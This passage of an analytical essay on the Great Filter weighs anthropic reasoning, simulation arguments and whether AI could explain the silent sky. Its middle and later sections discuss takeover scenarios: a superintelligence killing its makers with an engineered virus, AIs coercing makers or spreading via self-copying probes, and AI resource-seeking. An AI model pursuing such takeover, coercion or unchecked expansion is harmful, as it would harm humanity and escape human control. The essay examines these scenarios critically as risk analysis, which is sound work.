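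This is a welcome attempt to make the argument testable, but the test is weaker than it sounds. As in Hanson's model, an empty sky counts against slow expansion. If existing surveys would have noticed every expanding civilisation whose light has reached us, the prediction about speed disappears, while the pessimism about survival remains. Even if they would have noticed only one in ten, the 99.9 per cent figure falls to about 88 per cent. Olson and Ord say they have not worked out the real fraction.

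### Simulated observers

All these calculations assume that people who find themselves at our stage really are there. Bostrom's simulation argument puts this in doubt. He argues that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations like ours die out before they could run detailed simulations of people like us, nearly all those that could run them choose not to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

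SIA strongly favours the third possibility. Suppose first that there are no simulations. Let p be the chance that a star gives rise to a civilisation like ours, and q the chance that such a civilisation expands. Suppose also that the silence of the sky implies that p·q is near 10^−10. If p is initially equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 10^−10 and 1, SIA makes each range about ten times as likely as the one below it. There is then about a 90 per cent chance that p is above one in ten, which would put q close to 10^−10. Civilisations would then develop easily but almost never expand, as Grace found.

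Suppose a civilisation that settles galaxies could run a trillion simulated people with experiences like ours for every real person in Grace's universe of doomed civilisations. A universe with such a civilisation would contain a trillion times as many people who might be you, so SIA multiplies its odds by a trillion. Even someone who thought there was only a one in a million chance that such simulations are possible and that the people in them are conscious would end up favouring that idea by a million to one.

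Counting simulated people reverses the conclusion about the filter. A universe contains the most simulated people when expanding civilisations control nearly all the matter within reach. About one such civilisation per reachable region is enough, so it makes little difference whether civilisations are rare and usually expand or common and seldom do. A universe in which virtually every civilisation fails at our stage contains far fewer simulated people. SIA therefore gives an overwhelming reason to think that we are simulated, but no strong reason to expect a late filter in the unsimulated world.

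Olson and Ord cite Carl Shulman and Bostrom among those who give reasons to doubt SIA. According to a commenter on *Very Bad News*, Shulman and Bostrom largely dismiss Grace's conclusion because SIA, followed to its conclusion, implies that we live in a simulation. Rejecting SIA may not avoid this implication, since *That is not dead which can eternal lie* suggests that SSA may support it too.

However, SIA again supports a late filter if we assume that we are not simulated. We then exclude simulated people from the count, so SIA favours universes with many real civilisations at our stage. There may be a late filter for us even if we are simulated. Simulating an early civilisation takes much less computation than simulating one that has spread to the stars, so most simulated civilisations like ours would presumably never get that far, perhaps because someone would switch off the simulation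 first.

I think this answer is correct as probability theory, but the assumption needs a justification, since SIA implies that it is almost certainly false. The usual justification is that our choices matter far more if we are real, because they could then affect the future of a whole region of the universe. So it might be sensible to act as if we were real while believing that we probably aren't. This argument is about the stakes of a decision rather than where the filter probably lies.

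### Decisions without probabilities of being someone

Some researchers prefer to start from decisions. In Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, a person treats their choice as one that everyone in the same position makes together, and picks the option with the best overall result by their own standards. They don't have to say how likely they are to be one observer or another.

Suppose the machine in the coin-toss example offers everyone who wakes up a ticket that pays one pound if the coin landed tails. People who care about the total winnings should pay up to 91 pence each, because ten people collect after tails and only one loses after heads. They bet as if they accepted SIA. People who care about the average winnings per person should pay no more than 50 pence, as if they accepted SSA and had not yet seen their room number. The two groups seem to disagree about probability, but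 their bets differ because of their values.

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* applies these ideas to the expanding civilisations of Hanson and colleagues. Under SIA, or for someone who uses anthropic decision theory and wants to maximise total welfare, many such civilisations will almost certainly appear in the part of the universe we could ever affect. Under SSA, or for someone who cares about average welfare, there is about an 85 per cent chance that none will. The SSA result depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, an uncertainty that also weakens Hanson's claim that we are early.

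Acting well can also mean giving little weight to the most probable world. In the simulated universe where observations like ours were most likely, only about 2.5 per cent of civilisations at our stage went on to expand. But people who want to maximise total welfare, and who think their influence grows with the resources a civilisation from Earth would control, should act as if they lived in a universe where about 90 per cent do. Their choices would achieve little in a universe where nearly every civilisation fails whatever it does. Anthropic decision theory therefore doesn't establish whether a late filter exists, and some people who use it have reason to act as if there were none.

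### Whether survivors underestimate past dangers

A separate dispute concerns what we can learn from Earth's history. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the geological record makes deadly catastrophes look rarer than they are. We could never find evidence that an asteroid wiped out our ancestors, because we would not exist if one had. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the possible histories that no one could observe.

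They give the example of a supervolcano that has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in a given million years, with a one in ten chance that humanity survives an eruption. The chance of an eruption that we survive is 5 per cent, and the chance of no eruption is 50 per cent. Given that we exist, the probability that there was an eruption is therefore 5/55, or about 9 per cent. The true risk of 50 per cent is 5.5 times as high. They conclude that we should have no confidence at all in estimates based on the past for an event that would certainly have killed us.

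Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that we need to infer the true risk from the record we find, whereas this calculation assumes the risk and predicts the record. Suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption. That record is about 72 times as likely if the risk per period is one in eleven as it is if the risk is one in two. The chance of surviving the eruption is one in ten in both cases, so our survival is not evidence for the higher risk.

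Survivors tend to have seen unusually few eruptions, as Ćirković and colleagues argue, but a long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. He compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who lives on Mars and knows everything Jack knows about Earth's history. Jill would still exist if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she could have observed it. She should therefore estimate the risk from the observed frequency in the ordinary way. Jack has the same evidence about eruptions, and it is hard to see why he should draw a different conclusion from it.

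Survivorship bias does occur in other cases. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet, their survival is little evidence that the diet prolongs life, because he would have found such people anyway. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be excellent evidence. Thomas argues that we cannot simply assume our own case is like the first study.

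The correction changes some estimates greatly. Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years, which favors an annual risk of natural extinction of one in 100 million over a risk of seven in 100,000 by a factor of about a million. Some researchers worried that our survival is weak evidence about the risk if a species needs most of that time to become able to study its past. Thomas replies that surviving that long is itself evidence of a low risk.

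His argument seems right to me, and it doesn't require a choice between SSA and SIA. If the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be one in two or one in ten, and the world would end after two years in any case, then someone alive in the second year should give the higher risk a probability of 5/14, or about 36 per cent, under both rules. Thomas expects controversy over his view that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on how many observers a catastrophe would leave. *Against Anthropic Shadow* had already reached much the same conclusion, but acknowledged that its argument might be missing something, because so many clever people accepted the shadow.

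The argument helps only with dangers that have a long record. Ćirković and colleagues list AI among existential risks but focus on natural ones, and Thomas notes that we have little evidence about catastrophes that a new technology would cause.

### When nobody knows which rule is right

Grace's conclusion depends on one of the main rules being correct, and several writers reject that condition. *Antropocentric Bias* holds that mainstream anthropic reasoning is incoherent and fails to connect with the selection effects that statisticians study. Lacki argues that facts about who or where you are do not directly constrain physical theories. Thomas would rather keep ordinary reasoning about known chances and not worry much about what someone with no idea who they are should believe.

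Lacki also gives a reason to distrust any rule that produces such enormous numbers. SSA can count against some broad classes of theories by a factor of more than 10^40. If astronomers discovered a galaxy-spanning society, a person who trusted such factors would have to conclude, unreasonably, that the astronomers had faked their data, because even a one in a billion chance of a hoax would seem more likely than the discovery. When an argument yields odds of a million to one, the chance that its rule is mistaken matters much more than the size of the odds.

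The woman could allow for this by dividing her confidence among the rules. Suppose she gives a 10 per cent chance to SIA as Grace uses it, and 90 per cent to views on which her existence tells her nothing about the filter. SIA would make her practically certain of a late filter and the other views would leave her at 20 per cent, which averages to 28 per cent. A convinced supporter of SIA would dispute this averaging, but it stops one doubtful premise from deciding the result. If she gave SIA a 50 per cent chance, the average would be 60 per cent, a larger rise than the discovery of many oxygen-rich planets would produce. She would also have to decide whether she is justified in setting aside the possibility that she is simulated, because SIA gives her strong reason to expect a late filter only if she does so.

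## Whether AI could be the filter

A late filter has to stop nearly every civilisation at about our stage. AI is an obvious candidate, because any technological species might invent it. The astronomer Michael Garrett has argued in detail that AI could be the reason radio telescopes pick up no signals. That is possible, but many other things would explain the lack of signals equally well. An AI that outlived its makers might also be easier to detect than they were.

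### Garrett's argument

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way, and they develop AI and then superintelligence early in their technical history. He assumes this at the outset.
2. AI threatens any civilisation that shares a planet with it. Rival groups build AI into their weapons, and its speed could escalate a conflict into nuclear war. A superintelligence would no longer need its makers. It might regard their demand for energy and space as a nuisance and kill them with an engineered virus.
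3. A species living on several planets would be safer, because an AI disaster on one planet would leave the others to learn from it.
4. AI comes first. It is mostly a matter of data and computing, whereas spaceflight runs into limits on energy and materials. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries. He expects the same order everywhere.
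5. Technical civilisations therefore last only about 100 to 200 years.

He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. The three astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1. For the product of the next three, the factors for life, intelligence and technology, he uses 0.1, an optimistic value that astronomers often assume, though he notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. This gives N ≈ 0.01·L. Here N is the number of civilisations transmitting in the galaxy at any one time, not the number of habitable planets as elsewhere. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations, and it would not be surprising if surveys had missed them.

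The fourth step generalises from a single species that has neither built a superintelligence nor settled another planet. Garrett also expects AI to be a key tool for settling other planets, which could narrow the gap between the two. The third step works better for nuclear war, which a colony on another planet might well survive, than for a hostile superintelligence. The colony would be a poor refuge from the latter, since Garrett describes machine civilisations as especially well adapted to space.

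The bigger difficulty is that the filter would have to be almost perfectly reliable. Garrett's formula implies that a new civilisation appears about every hundred years, which makes 100 million over 10 billion years. If only one in a million had settled a second planet before building a dangerous AI, a hundred would have survived. For the galaxy to contain no such survivors, the chance of surviving would have to be below about one in 100 million. It is plausible that AI usually develops faster than space travel, but much less plausible that it always does, even on planets with weak gravity or a habitable neighbour.

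### What the silence says about lifetimes

The failure of surveys to find anything is consistent with short lifetimes, as Garrett says, but also with very long ones. If the factors for life, intelligence and technology multiply to one in a million instead of one in ten, a lifetime of 10 million years also gives one civilisation in the galaxy. The table shows the lifetime that gives N = 1 for several values of that product.

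| Product of the factors for life, intelligence and technology | Lifetime that gives one civilisation at a time |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 years |
| 0.001 | 10,000 years |
| 0.000001 | 10 million years |
| 0.00000001 | 1 billion years |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The table covers only seven powers of ten, while Sandberg and colleagues let the rate at which life begins vary by more than 100 powers of ten.

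The surveys don't show that N is as low as one or two either, because they could easily have missed a hundred civilisations. If civilisations last 10,000 years, as Drake thought, Garrett's optimistic factors give about 100 of them at a time. If they were scattered evenly across a galactic disc 100,000 light years wide, the nearest would typically be over 4,000 light years away. Garrett writes that radio leakage like ours would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars, and that present telescopes cover too little of the sky at once to have much chance of catching a handful of stronger transmitters.

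The figure of 100 to 200 years therefore comes entirely from the argument about AI and space settlement. The radio silence doesn't contradict that argument, but it gives people who doubt it no reason to change their minds.

Garrett also mentions that astronomers have found no civilisations spanning whole planetary systems or galaxies. Hanson set out to explain this absence, which doesn't depend on anyone sending radio signals. But it is also the main problem for the idea that AI is the filter.

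### Machines that outlive their makers

Grace, Hanson and Sandberg have all objected to AI as the filter because an AI that wiped out its makers could colonise space itself. Distant astronomers would see the same altered stars whether the builders were biological or not, so the makers' extinction would explain an empty sky only if something also stopped the AI from spreading.

Only one of Garrett's two main scenarios, a nuclear war started by AI, could destroy both the machines and their makers. In the other, a superintelligence kills its makers with a virus and would still exist afterwards. Garrett's conclusion mentions calamities that end both the biological and the post-biological civilisation, but he doesn't explain what would destroy a superintelligence that had already defeated its makers.

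Machines would also make better colonists than their makers because they need no air or food and can stay dormant for thousands of years. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) discusses a paper by David Kipping, who thinks an old estimate that self-copying machines could fill a galaxy within 650,000 years still looks viable. He asks whether such machines should have spread to other galaxies by now. The energy needed is modest too. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev calculates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would have about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. That is roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on one square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. At that speed the probe would cross the galaxy in about 10 million years.

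Perhaps an AI would break down soon after destroying its makers. In reply to *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (Raiden, 2016), a commenter named Turchin wrote that an AI might halt for many reasons but could build self-copying probes before it crashed. For AI to be the filter in this way, every such AI would have to break down before it built probes.

An AI takeover is therefore one of the less promising explanations for the silence. An engineered disease that killed an entire species would explain it better, because it would leave nothing behind that could build a spaceship. This doesn't mean that such a disease is a greater threat to humanity than an AI takeover.

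### What the silence limits

So far, q has covered visible expansion by anyone, whether the makers or their machines. To ask about AI, we split q into two parts. Let q_h be the chance that the makers survive, stay in charge and expand visibly, perhaps with the help of machines. Let q_a be the chance that their AI replaces them and expands visibly. If these are the only two routes to visible expansion, then q = q_h + q_a.

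If N is again the number of possibly habitable planets, the expected number of visible civilisations is now N·p·(q_h + q_a). The formula depends only on the sum of the two chances, so the Great Silence can limit that sum but gives no evidence about their ratio.

Suppose N is 10^22 and p is 10^−12, so that 10 billion civilisations have reached our stage. The relation then limits q_h + q_a to about 10^−10. An optimist might think that the makers carry out nine in ten successful expansions, with q_h at 9 × 10^−11 and q_a at 10^−11. A pessimist might swap the two numbers. Since both expect one visible civilisation and give an empty sky a 37 per cent chance, further searches that find nothing will not bring their estimates closer together.

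People who work on AI safety want to know whether an AI's makers keep control of it, which is what the optimist and the pessimist disagree about. The formula also omits the chance that an AI destroys or permanently subdues its makers and never expands. In the example, the sky would look the same whether that chance were close to zero or close to one.

The silence could be indirect evidence about the ratio if there were reason to think that AI expands more reliably than its makers do. A high rate of AI takeovers would then make the sum larger, so an empty sky would be evidence against a high rate.

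### The reverse argument

Some people use this connection to argue that the empty sky is good news about AI. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a post on the LessWrong mirror GreaterWrong, combines two rules of thumb. The first is that humanity is probably not special, so whatever can happen here has probably happened in many other places. The second is that trends tend to continue. If AI became far more capable than its makers and took their planet for its own purposes, the trend would eventually lead to engineering visible from far away. We see none, so either we are unique or the trend stops first.

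The post's author favours a limit on growth as the explanation. According to the post, humanity's energy use has increased by about seven orders of magnitude, and something should stop that growth within another five to seven orders of magnitude. The author concedes that the limit might be self-destruction, but sees no reason to worry about AI in particular, because it would be very odd for an AI to take over the Earth and then stop growing before anyone elsewhere could see it.

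One commenter replied that the argument leaves out half of the evidence. We see no sign of AIs that destroyed their makers, but we also see no sign of civilisations that survived AI and spread. If the first absence shows that AI takeovers are rare, the second equally shows that surviving AI is rare. The commenter thought it sensible to conclude that other star systems are less like ours than we assumed. Perhaps nobody else has reached the stage at which AI becomes a danger.

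A small calculation shows how much depends on these two points. Suppose someone is undecided whether AI replaces its makers in 90 per cent of civilisations at our stage or in 10 per cent. Suppose also that an AI which takes over always expands visibly, and that makers who keep control never do. The table gives the chance of an empty sky if AI takes over in 90 per cent of civilisations (first column of numbers) and if it does so in 10 per cent (second column).

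| Assumption | Empty sky if takeovers are common | Empty sky if takeovers are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Five civilisations expected at our stage, and makers in control stay home | 1.1% | 61% |
| One-thousandth of a civilisation expected, and makers in control stay home | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Five civilisations expected, and makers in control also expand | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Under the assumptions in the first row, the silence favours rare takeovers by a factor of 55, and the reverse argument works. It fails in the second row because there were hardly any civilisations to be taken over, and in the third because every civilisation expands visibly whether or not AI takes over.

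Someone who gives the first two rows equal weight and starts with a 50 per cent chance that takeovers are common should lower it to about 39 per cent. Even this drop assumes that makers who stay in control do not colonise space. The reverse argument therefore offers a little comfort to people who think that civilisations are fairly common and that only machines would colonise space, but most people have no strong reason to believe both.

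Another commenter questioned how much astronomers would have noticed, pointing out that the best catalogue of individual stars in the Milky Way contains only about 1 per cent of them. Searches for the waste heat of Dyson spheres, which are swarms of solar collectors around stars, have examined tens of thousands of candidates. The commenter also compared us to squirrels who expect a superintelligence to hoard nuts on an astronomical scale. The post's author replied that a Dyson sphere must still radiate nearly as much energy as its star, but granted that a few might have escaped notice.

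Even if something limits all growth, an AI takeover would still be harmful, because an AI could take the Earth from us without ever leaving the solar system. A third commenter said that humans should still want to be safe and in control when they reach the limit.

Miller (2019) argues in *When two existential risks are better than one* that we should possibly be more optimistic if we had convincing evidence for both a late filter and a hostile AI than if we had it for only one. He treats the two risks as anti-correlated because humanity can fall to at most one of them. An AI that would destroy us and then fill the galaxy cannot be the reason the galaxy is empty.

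Whether two alarms, each of them evidence for a different danger, are more reassuring than one depends on how often each is false. Suppose a late filter, a hostile AI and a safe future start out equally likely, and each alarm is nine times as likely when its own danger is real as when it isn't. One alarm then leaves a 9 per cent chance of a safe future. Two leave only 5 per cent, because there are two likely dangers instead of one. The result reverses if false alarms are much more common in a safe world than in a world that faces the other danger. Suppose each alarm has a 90 per cent chance of sounding if its own danger is real, 10 per cent if the future is safe and 1 per cent if the other danger is real. One alarm then leaves a 10 per cent chance of safety, but two leave 36 per cent. Miller says only "possibly", and it isn't obvious that false alarms behave this way. The argument also assumes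 that the hostile AI would expand, which some would not.

### AI catastrophes that would leave the sky empty

An AI can be the filter only if it ruins its makers' future and also remains undetected by distant observers. This might happen in several ways.

- AI weapons start a war that destroys the makers and the machines, as Garrett suggests. Such a war would have to leave no group able to rebuild.
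- The AI kills its makers and then stops working, perhaps because it still relied on them for repairs or spare parts. It would have to fail before it launched any working self-copying probes.
- The AI kills its makers and chooses to stay small. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, another GreaterWrong post, observes that this takes two separate choices, one to eradicate and one to contain itself, so fewer sets of values would lead to it.
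- The AI lets its makers live but prevents them from ever expanding. The same post considers coercion the most likely of the silent outcomes, because an AI might have many different reasons to forbid expansion. It might consider growth dangerous or immoral, or fear that distant colonies would come to hold different values.

The last outcome would be an existential catastrophe without extinction if it deprived the makers of most of their potential. But the title of the post is too strong, because the silence would point to domination only if we had already ruled out an early filter, which nobody has done.

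Suppose someone adds up the chances of all the silent AI catastrophes and arrives at 27 per cent. The figure is invented, since nobody has data on these outcomes, but it can show what sort of claim would explain the silence. If each civilisation independently has a 27 per cent chance of failing in this way, the chance that ten civilisations all do is 0.27^10, or about two in a million. For the 100 million civilisations implied by Garrett's formula, the chance would be a decimal point followed by more than 50 million zeros. An independent risk of this size would be alarming for one planet, but it would not explain the silence of a galaxy with that many civilisations.

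The 27 per cent could instead be someone's confidence in a single cause that operates everywhere. For example, some fact about intelligence may make every advanced AI shut down or refuse to leave home after subduing its makers. This cause would then stop either every civilisation or none, and the chance that it stops them all would be 27 per cent whether there were ten or 100 million.

Only a cause of the second kind can be the filter, and an empty sky would be some evidence for it. If the person gave 27 per cent to a universal cause, 43 per cent to an early filter and 30 per cent to a crowded universe, an empty sky would rule out the crowded universe and raise the universal cause to 39 per cent and the early filter to 61 per cent. But the increase to 39 per cent is only as well founded as the original 27 per cent, which would have to be based on what we know about AI.

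It is hard to see what could make such a cause universal. Garrett relies on competition between groups and on the slowness of government. These may be common, but a species with a single government, or one that spent a thousand years developing AI carefully, would be an exception. A fact about the nature of intelligence would be more reliable than one about politics, but nobody has found one that makes all powerful machines both deadly to their makers and unable or unwilling to travel.

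### Machines without a reason to leave

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in May 2026 that AI might keep civilisations at home without harming them. His article is in Russian, but Ivliev describes its argument. As civilisations become too complex for people to manage, they hand more strategic decisions to AI. If the main reasons for colonising the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI will decide against it. In this account, the AI's makers might be alive and content on their own planet, so the silence isn't evidence of any catastrophe.

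Rationality doesn't determine what an AI wants. A rational AI would ignore prestige only if its goals gave prestige no value, and other goals could favour expansion. Carlsmith's argument for AI risk starts from the idea that more resources help with almost any goal. If he is right, Popov's rational AI would often want more than one planet can supply. Researchers could compare the two views on Earth by giving capable AI systems a variety of long-term goals and observing how often they seek resources far beyond their immediate needs. Systems trained on human writing may be a poor guide to alien machines, but frequent resource-seeking would be a reason to doubt that AI generally prefers to stay on its home planet. Finding even one ancient alien probe would refute the universal version of Popov's claim.

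Ivliev accepts that an AI might have no interest in empires, but thinks it would still want backups. In Universe Today's account of his argument, an AI would consider it too risky to keep everything on one planet. He expresses this as pV > c, where p is the chance, per billion years, of a local disaster that would end a civilisation without backups, V is the value the civilisation places on its survival, and c is the cost of sending backups to other stars. Once machines can build and launch probes without help, c becomes tiny, so even a small risk would justify sending them.

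This is a reasonable argument for some expansion, but besides energy, c includes the risk that a distant copy changes over time and becomes a rival. Ivliev expects civilisations to limit copying and to keep the ability to shut colonies down, but an order sent to a colony 100 light years away takes a century to arrive. A cautious AI might decide that it is safest not to copy itself. But a few less cautious AIs would be enough to populate the galaxy, so Ivliev considers universal restraint an unlikely explanation.

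He concludes that no old, stable civilisation within reach of us ever achieved autonomous industry in space, the threshold after which expansion becomes easy. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from it. The difficulty of making AI safe might be one reason others never reached that threshold, but his account is equally consistent with life hardly ever beginning.

Ivliev treats the lack of probes in the solar system as evidence that nobody sent any. But he also expects expansion to be quiet, with small probes that are dormant most of the time, and says that searches for artefacts remain underdeveloped. If past searches had only a one in a thousand chance of noticing a dormant probe, finding none should lower our confidence that one is here by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

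Better searches could change that. Ivliev would search the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits, and look around nearby stars for weak signs such as unexplained lights on a planet's night side. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests looking for unusual ratios of thorium-232 to neodymium-144 or barium-137. A probe that stopped here to copy itself could have built nuclear reactors from lunar materials for energy, and these would have left such ratios. Ellery thinks traces of mining on asteroids would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes, so the Moon is the better place to search. He also suggests that a visiting probe might have buried artefacts there.

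Finding such traces would confirm that machines can spread without altering stars. A thorough search that found nothing would support Ivliev's view that nobody nearby passed the threshold, but it would not show whether AI was the reason.

### Extinction by low birth rates

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that the filter is falling birth rates. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, close to the 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. The curve Dougan fits to this decline levels off at 1.35. If birth rates follow that curve, the population falls to 10 million in about 2549 and to 10,000 in about 3002. If the rate fell to 0.6 instead, the population would reach 10,000 by 2434. He expects any intelligent species to follow the same path once it has no predators, keeps most of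 its young alive, controls its own reproduction and lives well enough to prefer other things to children.

AI has a secondary role in this scenario. A shrinking population might make life harder, which could lead people to have more children again. Dougan thinks machines will prevent this recovery by doing the work of the missing people and keeping everyone comfortable, and will then stop when the last person dies.

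Some of the paper's figures are wrong. Dougan writes that the birth rate has fallen by 15 per cent a year since 2016, but to reach 2.2 at that pace, it would have had to be nearly 7 in 2016, well above the 1963 peak he reports.

The larger problem is that low birth rates would have to persist for dozens of generations in every part of the population. Suppose 1 per cent of people belong to communities that average three children per woman, and that their children stay and do the same. If everyone else averages 1.35, these communities would make up half the population after about six generations, or less than two centuries. Dougan uses natural selection to explain why dominant species have few offspring, but selection would also favour groups that kept having more. Low birth rates may well shrink the human population for a long time without causing extinction.

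Demographers can test much of this. Dougan's forecast would fail if rich countries returned to 2.1 children per woman and stayed there, or if most children raised in large-family communities remained in them. Testing the claim about other species would require finding several of them at different stages of development.

Dougan also argues from the silence that machines will not become conscious. If they did, he reasons, they would outlast their makers and colonise the universe, and we don't see this. The argument has the same weakness as the reverse argument, because perhaps nobody else has ever built such machines. It also assumes that colonising requires consciousness. A probe that mined asteroids and copied itself would spread whether or not it felt anything, so an empty sky is no stronger evidence against conscious machines than against unconscious ones that can copy themselves.

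## What cosmic premises imply for present choices

People who take the Great Filter seriously, or who are impressed by how many stars our descendants could reach, often think these ideas should change what humanity does. Most advice based on the filter is either too general to act on or useful only if the filter is still ahead of us. Advice based on the number of reachable stars depends on how safe humanity will be in later centuries, which nobody knows.

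### More caution, but about what?

Hanson wrote in 1998 that if our prospects are bleak, we should look for plausible disasters and take them especially seriously. He suggested that we might protect ecosystems even if doing so substantially slowed economic growth, and take particular care with physics experiments that could destroy the world. We might also give a much higher priority to refuges like Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona where eight people lived for two years in the early 1990s, so that someone would survive a great disaster. He wanted more research on the filter to find out whether such sacrifices were necessary.

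In a 2010 post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson calculated that our prospects would be poor even if only a small part of the filter lay ahead. Astronomers can see more than 10^20 old stars, and none has produced a visible civilisation, so the whole filter reduces the odds of one arising by at least 20 powers of ten. If a tenth of that reduction, or two powers of ten, lies ahead, our chance of expanding is below 1 per cent.

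This would be a strong reason for caution, but it wouldn't show which danger to work on. Suppose a government puts the risk of human extinction this century at 10 per cent: 5 points from an AI takeover, 4 from engineered disease and 1 from nuclear war. It then doubles the total to 20 per cent because the sky is empty. Doubling every item would be a mistake, because an AI that took over and expanded would not leave the sky empty. Most of the extra 10 points should go to poorly understood dangers that leave no trace. If engineered disease gets 9 of them and nuclear war gets 1, disease rises to 13 points while AI stays at 5.

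Even then, the government needs to know what its money would achieve. A vaccine programme that removed a tenth of the risk from disease would reduce that risk by 0.4 points before the change and by 1.3 points after it. But the extra 9 points come from the possibility that disease kills nearly every civilisation, including those that had vaccine programmes, so there is no reason to expect the programme to remove a tenth of those points.

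Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020). They grouped the Great Filter with the doomsday and simulation arguments, and gave the group their lowest rating for rigour, for handling uncertainty and for usefulness to policymakers. They accept that such arguments can help people choose a prior. They had heard of only one estimate of extinction risk based on the filter, in a 2006 working paper that its author never published and that they could not find online.

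Ordinary methods have problems too. Beard and colleagues mention two estimates of the chance that influenza research will cause a pandemic, which differ by more than seven orders of magnitude although both come from the same simple model. That model multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection escapes. People who disagree about the result can find out which number they disagree about and collect data on laboratory infections, but nobody can do the same with the filter.

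### Strategies that others would have tried

Miller and Felton (2017) argue in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management* that the Fermi paradox should nudge us away from "low hanging fruit", meaning strategies that are cheap, have few side effects and look likely to work. They reason that earlier civilisations are most likely to have tried these strategies, and that if those civilisations failed anyway, we should think less of the strategies. Turchin and Yampolskiy quote the main passage at length in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*.

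Carl Shulman had made a similar argument in *Future Filter Fatalism* (Reflective Disequilibrium, 2012), using a story from decision theory. In Damascus, Death tells a man that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, but Death has foreseen this and finds him there. Shulman thinks a civilisation facing a strong late filter is in the same position. If almost all civilisations like ours fail to colonise the stars, they almost never adopt a strategy that works. Our adopting a strategy is then strong evidence that it will fail.

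Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this evidence could be. Suppose the filter is late, a million civilisations have reached our stage, and half of them agreed to ban the most dangerous technologies. If a ban led to expansion once in 100,000 attempts, we would expect about five successes, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1 per cent. But if only one civilisation in a million would think of some other strategy, we would expect one earlier attempt, and there would be a 37 per cent chance that nobody had tried it. An empty sky would then not be very surprising, even if that strategy always worked.

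If a strong filter lies ahead of us, almost every civilization that reaches our stage fails, so only a strategy that hardly any of them adopt could have a good chance of getting us past it. Reflective Disequilibrium notes that knowing about the Great Filter isn't unusual enough, since many other civilizations would have thought of it too. A strategy might qualify if it became possible only through a bizarre fluke. Other strategies might still improve our chances, but with them we would remain almost certain to fail.

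Good candidates are hard to find. Miller and Felton suggest using knowledge that earlier civilisations could not have had. They argue that if nobody could have detected dark energy a billion years ago, because the universe had not expanded enough, we should put extra resources into studying whether it can help us escape the filter. This fits the logic, but it is hard to see how dark energy would help against a threat such as an epidemic. They also suggest launching self-copying probes as soon as possible, because a successful launch would be evidence that the filter was behind us.

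In a 2020 lecture, Miller compared humanity to a climber who believes everyone who tried the mountain before him died. According to Speculative Nonfiction's *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020), he proposed broadcasting into space as loudly as possible for a month and watching for strange activity. Miller thought that over the next few centuries aliens were less likely to wipe us out than bioterrorism or runaway AI. The blog post rejects the experiment as not worth the risk to our descendants.

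Turchin and Yampolskiy would make some decisions at random. They quote a comment by Vladimir Slepnev about an exam whose only question is what fruit the examiner is thinking of. If a student as clever as you has already failed, that student probably said "apple", so you should say something else. With 100 failed civilisations before us, they recommend about seven random yes-or-no choices about which technologies to develop. Seven choices allow 128 combinations, so our chance of survival would be about one in a hundred at best.

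But they argue that if every civilisation chose at random, most would choose badly, and random choice could itself be the filter. They therefore propose tossing a coin first to decide whether to use the random method at all.

### The same strategies if the filter is early

If the filter is early, no one has tried these strategies before us, so there are no failures to learn from. The woman in the earlier examples thinks an early filter is 80 per cent likely and a late one 20 per cent. Suppose ordinary evidence suggests that a treaty on engineered diseases would add 10 percentage points to humanity's chance of a good future. She assumes the treaty would add practically nothing if the filter is late, so its expected benefit is 8 points. If it was the best of the ordinary options before she read Shulman, it still is, because his argument discounts the others in the same way.

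Random choice does much worse. Suppose it lowered humanity's chances from 90 to 60 per cent with an early filter and raised them from 0 to 1 per cent with a late one. For someone who thinks an early filter is 80 per cent likely and a late one 20 per cent likely, the expected loss would be 24 percentage points and the expected gain a fifth of a point. Turchin and Yampolskiy accept that random choice makes sense only for people who are sure that every other explanation of the silence is false.

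Miller and Felton argue that the Fermi paradox should make us slightly more willing to try to build a self-improving superintelligence. They reason that a failed attempt might produce a paperclip maximiser, an AI that spreads through space and turns everything into whatever its goal specifies, such as paperclips. We see no sign of any, so perhaps few civilisations have tried this way of escaping the Great Filter, and it might still work.

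But we would also expect to see civilisations whose superintelligence had helped them to expand. If many civilisations reached our stage, hardly any built a superintelligence that spread through space for anyone's benefit. Perhaps something destroyed them before they could build one, in which case building one sooner might help us. Or perhaps superintelligence is impossible, or tends not to spread through space, in which case building one would not get us past the filter.

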